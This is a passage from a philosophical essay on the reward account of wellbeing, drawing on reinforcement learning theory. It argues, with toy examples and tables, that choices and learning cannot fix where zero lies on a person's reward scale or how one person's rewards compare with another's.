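| Anna | 3.5 | −6.5 |
| Ben | 0 | 0 |

Anna's best choices are the same under both functions, and so are Ben's. We could therefore watch them make those choices all their lives without finding out which of them had the higher total.

Watching them learn might not help either. In *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, Wiewiora (2003) compares a learner that receives the extra reward F with one that receives no extra reward but starts with expectations higher by Φ. Suppose two children walk from the hall, where Φ is 0, to the kitchen, where Φ is 4, and get a biscuit worth 1. All other expectations are zero.

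| Child | Reward | Discounted value expected in the kitchen | Value expected in the hall | δ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gets extra reward | 1 + 3.6 = 4.6 | 0 | 0 | 4.6 |
| Starts with higher expectations | 1 | 3.6 | 0 | 4.6 |

The prediction errors are equal, and Wiewiora proves that they stay equal as long as the two children have the same experiences. With nearly all the standard ways of choosing actions, both children then choose in the same way. If dopamine cells follow δ, we could not tell from recording them which child was getting more reward. A neuroscientist would have to find r separately from expectations. Butlin's definition doesn't help, because it identifies the reward function by its role in learning, and both children learn the same things.

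### Where zero lies

The simplest change is to add the same amount to every reward. In an endless life with γ = 0.9, adding 1 at each step adds 10 to the value of every option, so no choice changes. But the same change can make a year that looked bad look good. If a man's rewards over four seasons are −3, 1, 2 and −2, they total −2, and adding 1 to each raises the total to 2.

The constant matters because real lives end, and a longer life includes it more times. The table compares forty years with a reward of 3 a year to eighty years with a reward of 1 a year, without discounting.

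| Added to each year | Forty years | Eighty years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120 | 80 |
| 1 | 160 | 160 |
| 2 | 200 | 240 |

We could therefore infer where zero is from people's choices about living longer. If a man would rather die now than live through another year like the last one, perhaps that year was below zero. But natural selection has given people a strong aversion to dying, which may make them choose to live through years that are bad for them. We would then set zero too low and count too many lives as good.

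Bowling and colleagues' theorem sets the zero at the life in which nothing happens. A year gets a positive reward if a life consisting only of that year would be better than no life. This definition requires us to compare existing with never existing, and some philosophers doubt that either can be better for a person, since someone who never exists isn't there to be worse off.

In the need-based model, whether a life is worth having depends on how reward is defined. If reward is −0.1 times the drive, no life can score above zero, and anyone who is ever hungry scores below it. Ben's perfect life would be worth the same as no life. If reward is the fall in drive, Anna's life is well worth having. A hedonist has a more natural zero, an experience that is neither pleasant nor unpleasant. A defender of the reward account could use the same zero, particularly if valence is the brain's common scale,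 but pleasure would then determine which lives are worth living.

### Comparing one person with another

Multiplying all of someone's rewards by a positive number changes none of their choices, even between gambles. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out what unlimited evidence of different kinds can reveal about a reward function. Preferences between gambles over whole lives do not determine the zero point of the reward scale or the size of its unit.

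This matters whenever we have to decide whom to help. Suppose one spare dinner would give Farah a reward of 6 and Greg a reward of 4. Farah should get it. But if we double all of Greg's numbers, the dinner gives him 8, and we can't tell from his choices which set of numbers is right.

Oddly, people's mistakes could help. In a common model, someone choosing between two options picks the better one with probability

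1 / (1 + e^(−β × difference in return))

where β measures how careful they are. Small differences lead to more mistakes than large ones, so the error rate reveals how large the differences are. Skalse and colleagues show that enough noisy comparisons of this kind, including comparisons between an experience and nothing at all, would fix the rewards of every possible event. But they assume that we know β. If Greg picks the better option 88% of the time, the difference may be 2 with a β of 1, or 4 with a β of 0.5. He may have strong rewards and be careless, or have weaker ones and be careful.

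We could make people comparable by giving everyone's best hour the same top score and everyone's worst hour the same bottom score. But then a woman whose depression has dulled all her rewards would get the same top score as everyone else. Comparing brains directly might work better, since human brains are similar and hunger probably works in much the same way in most of them. But if Greg's reward neurons fire twice as fast as Farah's, he may be getting twice the reward, or the same reward from neurons that fire more readily. We can't tell which from how he learns or chooses, because doubling all his rewards and expectations would change neither.
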